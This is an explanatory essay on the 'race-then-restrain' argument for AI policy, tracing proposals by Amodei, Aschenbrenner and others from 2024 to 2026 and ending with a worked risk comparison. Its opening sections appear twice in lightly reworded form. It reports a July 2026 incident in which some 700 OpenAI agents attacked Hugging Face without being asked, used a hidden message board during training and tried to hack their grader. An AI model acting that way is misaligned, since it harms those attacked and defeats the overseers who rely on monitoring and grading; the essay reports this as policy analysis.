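# Winning the AI race first and limiting AI afterwards: the argument and its tests

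## What race-then-restrain argues

Race-then-restrain is the position that democracies should first secure a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) over authoritarian states, especially China, and then slow down or negotiate limits on the technology. Its supporters see a reason to go slowly, because AI systems may become capable enough to escape human control, and a reason to go fast, because an authoritarian government may get such systems first and use them to dominate other countries. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the position's best-known defender. Semafor summarized his January 2026 essay as arguing that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies, but carefully to avoid catastrophe.

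Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of data, and compute means the chips and computing time needed to train and run them. Nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, so its developers have to find out after training whether it does what they wanted. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Loss of control, which people fear if alignment fails in a very capable system, means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. A lead is the gap between one side's best models and the other's, which most writers measure in months. If China's best model today equals the best American model of six months ago, the American lead is six months.

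### Amodei's version of February 2025

Amodei stated the tension openly in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model near the frontier, and Amodei had responded with an essay supporting export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to a rival country. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that the AI safety community, including Amodei, had warned against racing for years, and asked how he had arrived at a policy for staying ahead.

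Amodei began by arguing that when two powers are level at every stage, each has good economic and military reasons to keep advancing, and neither can risk being careful. American opponents of AI safety laws say that if the United States slows itself down, China will jump ahead, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". He still wanted protection against the systems that American companies themselves build. With the caveat that "it may be futile, it may not work out", he proposed that the United States build a lead and use part of it for safety. If it were two years ahead, for example, it might take six months to make its own systems safe and still remain in front.

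Export controls matter to the argument because they hold a rival back, which widens the lead without any American company having to move faster. A country can also stay ahead by accelerating, but that uses up the time for caution that the lead was supposed to provide. Amodei still expected to need some acceleration, and he said that it is hard to both stay ahead and have time for caution.

He gave little weight to a treaty as the first step. Western AI companies are all bound by the same laws, so one of them can accept a burden knowing that its competitors must accept it too, but no authority can bind both the US and Chinese governments in this way. He guessed that agreements between the two might make things 10% safer, which would be worth having. For anything larger, both governments would need compelling evidence that AI threatened every country. He told those who wanted to stop development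 that producing this evidence should be their "number one task".

### The seven premises

Spread out into steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Loss of control and authoritarian dominance through AI are both real dangers, and both are near.
2. If the democracies stop alone, they hand the lead to China.
3. The democracies can build a lead and keep it.
4. They can convert that lead into time for safety work.
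5. Once ahead, the leader will use the time and slow down.
6. China will not respond in ways that make the race more dangerous.
7. The leader's strength will bring China to accept limits.

The evidence that each danger is near is different. On control, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for new alarm. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, had begun to speed progress across the industry. And that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki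 as believing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. These are judgements, not measurements, but they come from people who know the systems from the inside and have a commercial interest in building them.

The case for the other danger is weaker. Amodei holds that Chinese projects, even if they avoided alignment failures, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds this "more asserted than demonstrated" and inconsistent with Amodei's writing on safety, because the AI systems he describes as obedient weapons of the Chinese state are the same ones he warns may escape their makers' control. A supporter can answer that nobody knows which view is right, or that a government might gain a great deal from obedient systems before anyone builds uncontrollable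 ones. I think most readers would grant that this is a fair answer, but it makes the first premise a comparison of two uncertain probabilities.

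## What race-then-restrain argues

Race-then-restrain is the position that democracies should first secure a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) over authoritarian states, above all China, and then slow down or negotiate limits on the technology. Its supporters fear that AI systems may become capable enough to escape human control, which is a reason to go slowly. They also fear that an authoritarian government may get such systems first and use them to dominate other countries, which is a reason to go fast. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is a prominent defender. Semafor summarized his January 2026 essay as arguing that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies, yet carefully to avoid catastrophe.

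Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of data. Compute is the chips and computing time needed to train and run them. Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, so they have to find out after training whether it does what they wanted. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. If alignment fails in a very capable system, people fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. A lead is the distance between one side's best models and the other's, which most writers measure in months of progress. If China's best model today equals the best American model of six months ago, the American lead is six months.

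### Amodei's version of February 2025

Amodei openly acknowledged the tension in this argument in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released R1, a model near the frontier, and Amodei had responded with an essay supporting export controls, which legally limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to a rival country. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, said the AI safety community, including Amodei, had warned for years against racing, and asked how he had arrived at a policy for staying ahead.

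Amodei began with the case in which two powers are level at every stage, so each has good economic and military reasons to keep pushing. American opponents of AI safety laws say that if the United States slows down, China will jump ahead, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". He still wanted protection against the systems that American companies build. He suggested that the United States build a lead and use part of it to make its own systems safe. With a two-year lead, for example, it might use six months for this work and remain ahead. He warned when introducing the idea that "it may be futile, it may not work out".

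Export controls matter to the argument because they widen the lead by holding the rival back, without any American company having to move faster. Accelerating can also keep a country ahead, but it uses up the time for caution that the lead is supposed to provide. Amodei still expected to need some acceleration, and he said that it is hard to both accelerate and leave time for caution.

He had little faith in a treaty as the first step. Western AI companies are all subject to the same laws, so each can accept a burden knowing that its competitors bear it too, but no such authority governs both the US and China. He guessed that agreements between the two countries might make things 10% safer, which would be worth having. Anything larger would require compelling evidence that AI threatened every country, and he told those who wanted to stop development that producing this evidence should be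 their "number one task".

### The seven premises

Spread out into steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Loss of control and authoritarian dominance through AI are both real dangers, and both are near.
2. If the democracies stop alone, they hand the lead to China.
3. The democracies can build a lead and keep it.
4. They can convert that lead into time for safety work.
5. Once ahead, the leader will use the time and slow down.
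6. China will not respond in ways that make the race more dangerous.
7. The leader's strength will bring China to accept limits.

The two dangers in the first premise rest on different evidence. On the danger of losing control of AI, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for new alarm. The first was that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, had begun to speed up progress across the industry. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer without being asked to. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub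 Pachocki, as believing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. These are judgements, not measurements, but they come from people who know the systems from inside and have a commercial interest in building them.

The case for the other danger is weaker. Amodei holds that Chinese projects, even if they avoided alignment failures, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls this "more asserted than demonstrated" and points out that Amodei is inconsistent, since he warns that developers may lose control of AI systems when he writes about safety but assumes a state would control the same systems when he writes about China. A supporter can answer that nobody knows which will turn out to be true, or that a government might gain a great deal from controllable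 systems before anyone builds uncontrollable ones. That seems fair, but it turns the first premise into a comparison of two uncertain probabilities.

Even Bauschard grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but it is unclear how much of the case against stopping depends on China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause, meaning a halt to the development of more capable models, "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues together that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to separate these reasons by saying whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, rivalry is the real obstacle and race-then-restrain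 is a second-best plan for a divided world; if not, he would not want to stop even if Beijing agreed to stop too.

The premise about building a lead depends on what counts as a lead. Bauschard lists a dozen things a country can lead in, from cyber defence to manufacturing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander divides the race into compute, the models that companies train with it, and the applications that use those models. He puts the United States far ahead in compute and thinks China most likely to dominate in applications. The distinction matters because the two dangers require different measures of a lead. A safety researcher wants to know how soon the rival will have a model capable enough to be dangerous. A general also wants to know who has more drones and factories, and a country could be ahead in models but behind in those.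 A lead in models can also shrink, for instance through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

A lead is enough to make AI safe only if researchers know what to do with the extra time and need no more of it than the lead provides. Amodei thinks that earlier calls for a slowdown failed the first condition because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones of 2023. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. With current models, he believes, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees about how much time is needed. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). He thinks that very low risk requires many years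 of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If he is right, a lead may still help, but it will not be enough by itself.

Whether the leader would slow down depends on politics. "The leader" is a country with several competing companies, any of which can spoil the plan. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) say that companies would have to agree on what a slower pace means and how to check compliance, and that the government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination and bind companies that would otherwise defect. In September 2026 they saw no interest from President Donald Trump and little chance that Congress would act in time. Anyone who opposes using the lead to slow down can also still warn that China will jump ahead, which was the reason given for building the lead.

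China's response could undo the plan. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. Official reactions to Amodei's September essay have been hostile so far. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fearmongering" when asked about the essay, and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". These statements are weak evidence of what China will do, but they show that Beijing sees the restrictions as containment.

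The last premise is that a lead would put the United States in a stronger bargaining position. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said that the plan could not be to crush adversaries, which he doubted would work. He hoped that the United States would use its lead to set up an international regime "from a place of strength", because from a place of weakness it would "just get dominated". Leicht and Singer describe another route to the same result, in which Beijing's position may change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. China would then negotiate out of fear of the technology, and American strength might have little to do with it. Amodei's remark that compelling evidence could move both powers fits this second route at least as well as the first.

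### Three strengths of the position

A supporter does not have to accept all seven premises in full. Every version of the argument assumes that both dangers are real, that stopping alone would be harmful, that the leader has some lead, that this lead can be turned into time, and that the leader is willing to use that time. Every version also assumes that China's response would reduce safety by less than the slowdown improves it. Only the most ambitious version assumes from the start that strength will bring China to accept limits.

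The decisive-lead version aims for a lead so large that the rival cannot resist the leader's terms. Amodei's 2024 "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains an advantage and offers others benefits for joining on its terms, comes closest. Success would bring the greatest reward, because a rival that accepts limits no longer puts the leader's safety work under time pressure. But this version requires the leader to race the longest before restraining itself, which means the longest exposure to loss of control. It also gives the rival the strongest motive to act early.

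In the ChinaTalk interview's version of the argument, a lead gives the leader time to be cautious. China doesn't need to agree to anything, but it has to be far enough behind that the leader can slow down and still stay ahead. That requires a wide lead, which is why Amodei put so much weight on export controls.

The most modest version is a slowdown no longer than the lead. Bauschard reports that Amodei, in his September 2026 essay, says development in the democracies can slow only by the amount of the American lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. The method is pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Daniel Eth, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine to the car. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*,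 gives the example of a cap on the compute that companies use for research while they go on deploying their models.

This version requires the least from China, but it may also achieve the least. Parrack puts the American lead in research and development at a few months, which is too short for a year or two of extra safety work. Parrack responds that the real American advantage is a multiyear lead in compute, with which the United States could slow down and still keep up. Amodei would combine approaches. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he expects tighter controls and better security to widen the lead over three to five years, and that he wants to coordinate with China later.

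Even those who begin with the modest version can't easily leave out that later step. A lead delays China's development of dangerous capabilities but does nothing to make Chinese systems safe once they have them. By then, China must have adopted adequate safety methods, the leader must be able to defend against Chinese systems that go wrong, or the two must have agreed on limits. Amodei hoped for the first when he said he would be happy to have DeepSeek copy Anthropic's methods.

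### The rival positions

Supporters of an immediate pause doubt that any available lead can provide enough time. Lifland would therefore halt AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume AI development only if those talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. The campaign group Pause AI, in its own account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, asks primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs.

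Supporters of unrestrained acceleration also fear China but discount the fear of losing control of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen calling Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI", and Kumari reports that Trump argued that "whoever wins AI wins". They treat the lead as the goal and have no plan to use it to proceed more cautiously.

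Supporters of reciprocal restraint would negotiate without first getting further ahead. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, for example, proposes a negotiated slowdown with China that limits how many gigawatts of new data centres can be built. This approach depends on both governments wanting the limits enough to keep them while each still has a chance of winning.

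## The proposals, from 2024 to 2026

Supporters of race-then-restrain have published their plans since mid-2024, mostly as long essays. The later plans differ from the earlier ones on when restraint should begin. In 2024, restraint was to come after the race was won. By September 2026, Amodei wanted the democracies to slow down while keeping their lead. He has wanted the United States to keep advanced chips out of China throughout this period.

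### Victory first, 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner used to work on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. On 4 June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript. He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, could arrive as soon as 2027. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to follow quickly because AGI systems could take over AI research. Kannegieter (2024) replied in Lawfare that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

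In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", Aschenbrenner discussed what governments should do if the forecast is right. He argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that China was still in the race. According to the summary published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), "the free world's very survival" is at stake. Aschenbrenner pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with much better technology destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost few of its own soldiers. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

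He also wanted the lead for the sake of safety. He argued that a country two years ahead could give up part of its lead to get alignment right, while one only two months ahead would rush through the most dangerous period, when AI systems were building their own successors. To gain a two-year lead, he wanted AI companies to guard their models and research secrets against Chinese spies, and he wanted the largest data centres to be in the United States or allied countries. He expected a government AI project by 2027 or 2028, because he didn't believe a startup could handle superintelligence.

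Limits on other countries come last in this plan. Aschenbrenner considered a treaty fanciful while the race was close, since either side could break it, sprint to superintelligence and win before the other caught up. He preferred to wait until China could see it would lose. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the technology's peaceful benefits, and China would accept safety norms and rules against spreading dangerous systems. His plan left room for some caution before the victory, but the leader would exercise it alone and could cut it short whenever China got too close.

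Critics argued that the first step of this plan would make the later ones harder. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's account is "performative" because it helps to create the dangerous world it claims only to describe. The essay draws on work by Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to remove threats to all of humanity in the twentieth century because they treated security as a matter of defending the nation. If that is right, a government that has spent years preparing to defeat China may be poorly placed to offer it a generous settlement. Aschenbrenner could answer that China's government will want superintelligence regardless of what Americans write about it.

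Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024. Most of it is about what AI could do for medicine, economic growth and poverty, but in the part on peace and governance he proposed the entente strategy. He credited the word "entente" to a forthcoming paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with long ties to the defence establishment. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark also attributes the term to Amodei and RAND, and adds that other people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

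The entente, a coalition of democracies, would first seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chains, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then use AI to gain military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to any country that supported the coalition. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would grow isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits. Amodei hoped that the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the upper hand that democracies had when the Soviet Union fell.

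Under this plan, only the adversaries restrain themselves. The democracies scale quickly, and Amodei does not ask them to stop and make their systems safe once they are ahead. His essay was about benefits, so the omission is only weak evidence of what he thought about safety at the time, but it is the subject of Tegmark's main objection. Tegmark calls the strategy flawed and contrary to American national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, because nobody can win a race to build systems that nobody knows how to control.

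### A lead to spend, 2025 and early 2026

Amodei said more about how the lead would come about in "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", published in January 2025 in response to DeepSeek's R1. He argued that the Chinese company had roughly matched American models seven to ten months old, and that its cost savings were normal for the industry. He saw this as no reason to give up on export controls. AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would still need millions of chips, he wrote, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.

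Amodei then described two possible worlds. If China obtained the millions of chips, both powers would have such systems. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a while, and they might be able to make the advantage permanent, since AI systems can help to build better AI systems. He said he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the scientific and medical benefits of AI. The essay proposed a way to gain a lead but no plan to slow down. He described such a plan days later in the ChinaTalk interview, with his example of spending six months of a two-year lead on safety.

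The next major essay was Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 and 20,000 words long (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Amodei wanted to map the risks of powerful AI and begin a "battle plan" against them, but he called it untenable to stop the technology or even slow it substantially. He argued that if one company held back, others would build the same thing almost as fast, and if all the companies in democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw no way to persuade those countries to stop, given what AI was worth to them and how hard an agreement would be to enforce.

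He did see room for slight moderation. Denying chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies would delay them by a few years, and the democracies could use that buffer to build AI more carefully and still win comfortably. Common laws and industry standards would keep their own companies from racing each other. This is the idea from the interview, with a larger buffer and a clearer account of who has to agree. The plan doesn't require China's consent, but it does require rules that bind all of the democracies' companies.

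Readers disagreed about how much restraint this amounted to. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi supported the export controls but read the ending of Amodei's essay as a commitment to keep racing, and thought such an adversarial framing was unlikely to lead to good outcomes. A critic in the magazine Current Affairs objected to the whole picture of good democracies uniting to stop bad autocracies, calling this view of international relations "shockingly simplistic". The critic was also alarmed that Amodei would hand such power to the American military under its current president.

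### Two texts from Anthropic, May and June 2026

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership" that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028, mainly by stopping Chinese developers from evading export controls and copying American models through distillation. In the company's view, Chinese developers had been able to follow closely because Washington had let them do both. Anthropic warned that the chance to stop them might not last long.

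Where it gives this figure, Anthropic says the safety benefit of such a lead is that it would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety and governance. It does not propose there to slow down by 12 months or any other amount. It also doesn't explain there why Chinese experts would be more willing to talk if they were further behind. They might want access to the leader's safety methods, or they might resent the restrictions that put them behind.

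A month later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* turned to the rules that American companies should face. He compared lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. Until then, Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws, such as SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, because the risks seemed too unclear for anything more precise. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei no longer thought these laws were enough. He pointed to his own company's model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown that frontier models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks.

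Amodei now wanted qualified outside testers to examine models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Mandatory testing restrains companies less than a slowdown does, because a company whose models pass can go on as fast as before. It also depends less on having a lead, since the United States could require such tests even if it were level with China, as long as the tests were quick.

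### Slowing down while staying ahead, September 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on 12 September 2026. Eight months after calling a substantial slowdown untenable, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons for the change, both developments since roughly the summer.

The first was recursive self-improvement, which he feared could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They find it less clear how much this will accelerate capabilities or whether it will create severe risks. One gap in the evidence concerns research taste, the judgement about which problems and experiments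 are worth pursuing. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, the first part of the same proposal, reports weaker evidence for fast improvement in taste than in software engineering.

The second reason was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. The evaluation group METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI's models had shared an improvised message board for months during training, and the company noticed it only after the attack.

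Amodei was most disturbed by how the agents had worked together. He wrote that some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and that they tried to hack into the program that was grading them. He conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. His argument was about what a more capable swarm with the same faults could do. He thought every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, since similar but less severe ones had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. His argument is an extrapolation, and its timing is his own estimate. But a large number of agents did pursue a goal that their developer had not given them, which had been a mostly theoretical worry when he wrote about the entente.

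The plan has three steps, which Amodei says companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess alignment during training as well as afterwards. Amodei compares this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for other companies.
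2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, and take seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

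Evaluators come first because the other steps depend on them. A company that slows down needs to know that its competitors have slowed down too, and evaluators working inside those competitors can check. Amodei also wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily, because laws take time. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted them to use the time they gained to run their operations more carefully, work on alignment, test models for longer and improve interpretability, the science of understanding what happens inside a model.

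Amodei said a key part of pacing was to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He wanted measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

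Amodei proposed less for the global step. TechRadar reports that he raised the possibility of a worldwide pause agreed among governments but thought it unlikely. He also mentioned the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear missiles from 1969 onwards. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to the Straits Times, the freelance policy adviser Falcucci thinks this precedent supports a different approach from the rest of the essay. He grants that export controls may be sound, but he doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger", and he would start from the vulnerability both sides share.

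### Part 2 and the question of a pause

The second essay, dated November 2026, turns the plan into an outline for American legislation, which Amodei wants built on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits, so that AI systems never fully take over the work of building their successors, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The speed limits are the most direct restraint in any of these texts, because they target the process he named in September as his first reason for alarm. He also restates the global step to include both halves of the strategy. The United States is to pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

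To hold that line, Amodei backs three bills: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports them too and agrees with Amodei that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic had already made some progress on the first step by starting to work with embedded evaluators. But thezvi finds that these evaluators have less access than employees, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

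Amodei's opinion of a pause has changed much less than his opinion of slowing down. In January he treated both as unworkable. By November he wanted a law to slow development, but he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He also promised that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". thezvi objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes AI can be built safely nor how he would find out that he was wrong. The argument from rivalry, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, is also a reason to continue even when safety looks doubtful, and Amodei does not say whether it would override the promise.

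### Proponents outside Anthropic

Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out to the Global Times, and the controls it wants would hurt them, so similar conclusions from people with other employers are useful. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI and co-author of the book *The Bitter Struggle*, keeps the older order, arguing that the United States should first build a technological lead over China and then use it to give priority to safety. GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* presents his argument in a discussion of chip restrictions and how authoritarian governments could use AI for surveillance and repression.

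Fist and Khan wrote their proposal in response to an open letter in which employees of AI companies called on governments to pace frontier AI development. Fist and Khan want to extend the American lead to allow more time for managing risks and to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. They would also develop technology for verifying agreements between countries that don't trust each other, so that a deal is possible if the government later wants one.

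Amodei thinks the time to slow down has come, but Fist and colleagues say they don't know whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, and they worry about badly designed regulation. They would prepare now and decide later. Their version of pacing starts with a threshold, a level of automated AI research at which severe risks become likely. If companies cross it, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

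### The proposals side by side

The table lists what each text requires. Anthropic's May 2026 paper and Amodei's June 2026 essay share a row because the paper covers the lead and the essay covers the rules.

| Proposal | How large a lead | How it is gained | What restraint follows | When | Agreed with whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | About two years rather than two months | Security at AI companies, data centres on home or allied soil, a government project | Extra alignment work, then safety norms and nonproliferation rules | Alignment work during the final sprint; rules once victory is certain | China, after it sees that it will lose |
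| Amodei, "Machines of Loving Grace", October 2024 | A clear advantage, perhaps temporary | Secure supply chains, fast scaling, blocking chips | Adversaries give up competing | After the coalition has military superiority | A growing coalition, adversaries last |
| Amodei, "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", January 2025 | Enough that only the US and its allies have the most powerful AI | Export controls | None in the essay; six months of safety work in the interview that followed | Once the US is about two years ahead | Nobody |
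| Amodei, January 2026 | A buffer of a few years | Denying chips and chipmaking equipment | Slight moderation of the pace | While the buffer lasts | Companies in democracies, under common rules |
| Anthropic, May 2026, and Amodei, June 2026 | 12 to 24 months | Ending evasion of export controls and distillation | Safety talks; mandatory outside testing | Lead by 2028; testing now | Chinese experts for the talks; US law for the testing |
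| Amodei, September 2026 | As large as possible | Chip controls, security against theft, measures against distillation | Slower growth of capabilities, checked by evaluators | Now, while keeping the lead | Companies in democracies, then China if possible |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Enough to afford precautions | Three export-control bills | A law with speed limits and pacing | Now | US lawmakers, with talks with China in parallel |
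| Fist and colleagues, 2026 | Longer than it is now | Measures on competition with China | Resources moved away from the riskiest research | If automated research crosses a threshold | AI companies, with diplomacy kept open |

The earlier plans require a lead of a year or more before the leader slows down. The United States does not have that lead; ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, or Amodei's of early 2025, it would therefore be too early to slow down. In September, Amodei in effect answered that the danger had arrived before the lead had, so the democracies would have to start slowing down while they were still trying to build that lead.

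Slowing down immediately, as the September version proposes, makes the plan more responsive to the danger but harder to carry out. A leader that builds a two-year lead before slowing down has a reserve if something goes wrong. One that slows down now must also slow China by roughly as much as it slows itself, or its lead will shrink from the first month. In the earlier versions, slow-acting export controls would only have delayed the slowdown, but in the September version they have to work while the slowdown is under way.

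## Weighing loss of control against authoritarian dominance

Race-then-restrain means accepting a greater risk of losing control of AI in return for a smaller risk that an authoritarian state uses it to dominate other countries. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how likely each outcome is, how bad each would be, and whether the leader slows down once it is ahead. An example with made-up numbers shows how these factors combine.

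### A worked comparison

The percentages in this table are illustrative and not taken from any forecast. The second-to-last column adds the two risks with equal weight, and the last column counts loss of control twice.

| Course of action | Loss of control | Authoritarian dominance | Total, equal weights | Total, loss of control counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race without slowing | 40% | 5% | 45 | 85 |
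| Restraint now | 10% | 20% | 30 | 40 |
| Race, then slow down | 15% | 5% | 20 | 35 |

Racing and then slowing down has the lowest total, but nobody can simply choose it. A government can only choose to race now, and it may or may not slow down later. The switch probability, p, is the chance that the leader has a lead to spend and does slow down before the danger point. If it does, the total is 20, and if it doesn't, the total is 45. With equal weights, the expected total for race-then-restrain is therefore:

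20p + 45(1 − p) = 45 − 25p

Restraint now has a total of 30. Race-then-restrain does better only if 45 − 25p is less than 30, which means p, the probability that the leader slows down in time, has to be more than 60%.

If loss of control counts double, the expected total becomes:

35p + 85(1 − p) = 85 − 50p

This must be less than 40, so 50p must be more than 45, and the threshold rises to 90%. That is a high threshold for a country whose president, according to Leicht and Singer, had shown no interest in slowing down.

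More generally, if loss of control is w times as bad as authoritarian dominance, the threshold is 1.2 − 0.6/w. At a weight of three, the threshold reaches 100%, so racing only ties with restraint now even if the leader is certain to slow down. At a weight of one half, it falls to zero, and racing is as good as restraint even if the leader never slows down. With these percentages, the promise to slow down matters only to people whose weight is between one half and three.

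Small changes in the percentages matter almost as much. With equal weights, raising the risk of dominance under restraint now from 20% to 25% lowers the threshold from 60% to 40%, and cutting it to 10% raises the threshold to 100%. If racing and then slowing down carries a 20% risk of losing control instead of 15%, because some of the danger comes during the race, the threshold rises to 75%.

### Where the probabilities come from

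Researchers have at least tried to measure opinion about loss of control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But power-seeking AI could emerge without causing a catastrophe, so this result doesn't give the probability of losing control.

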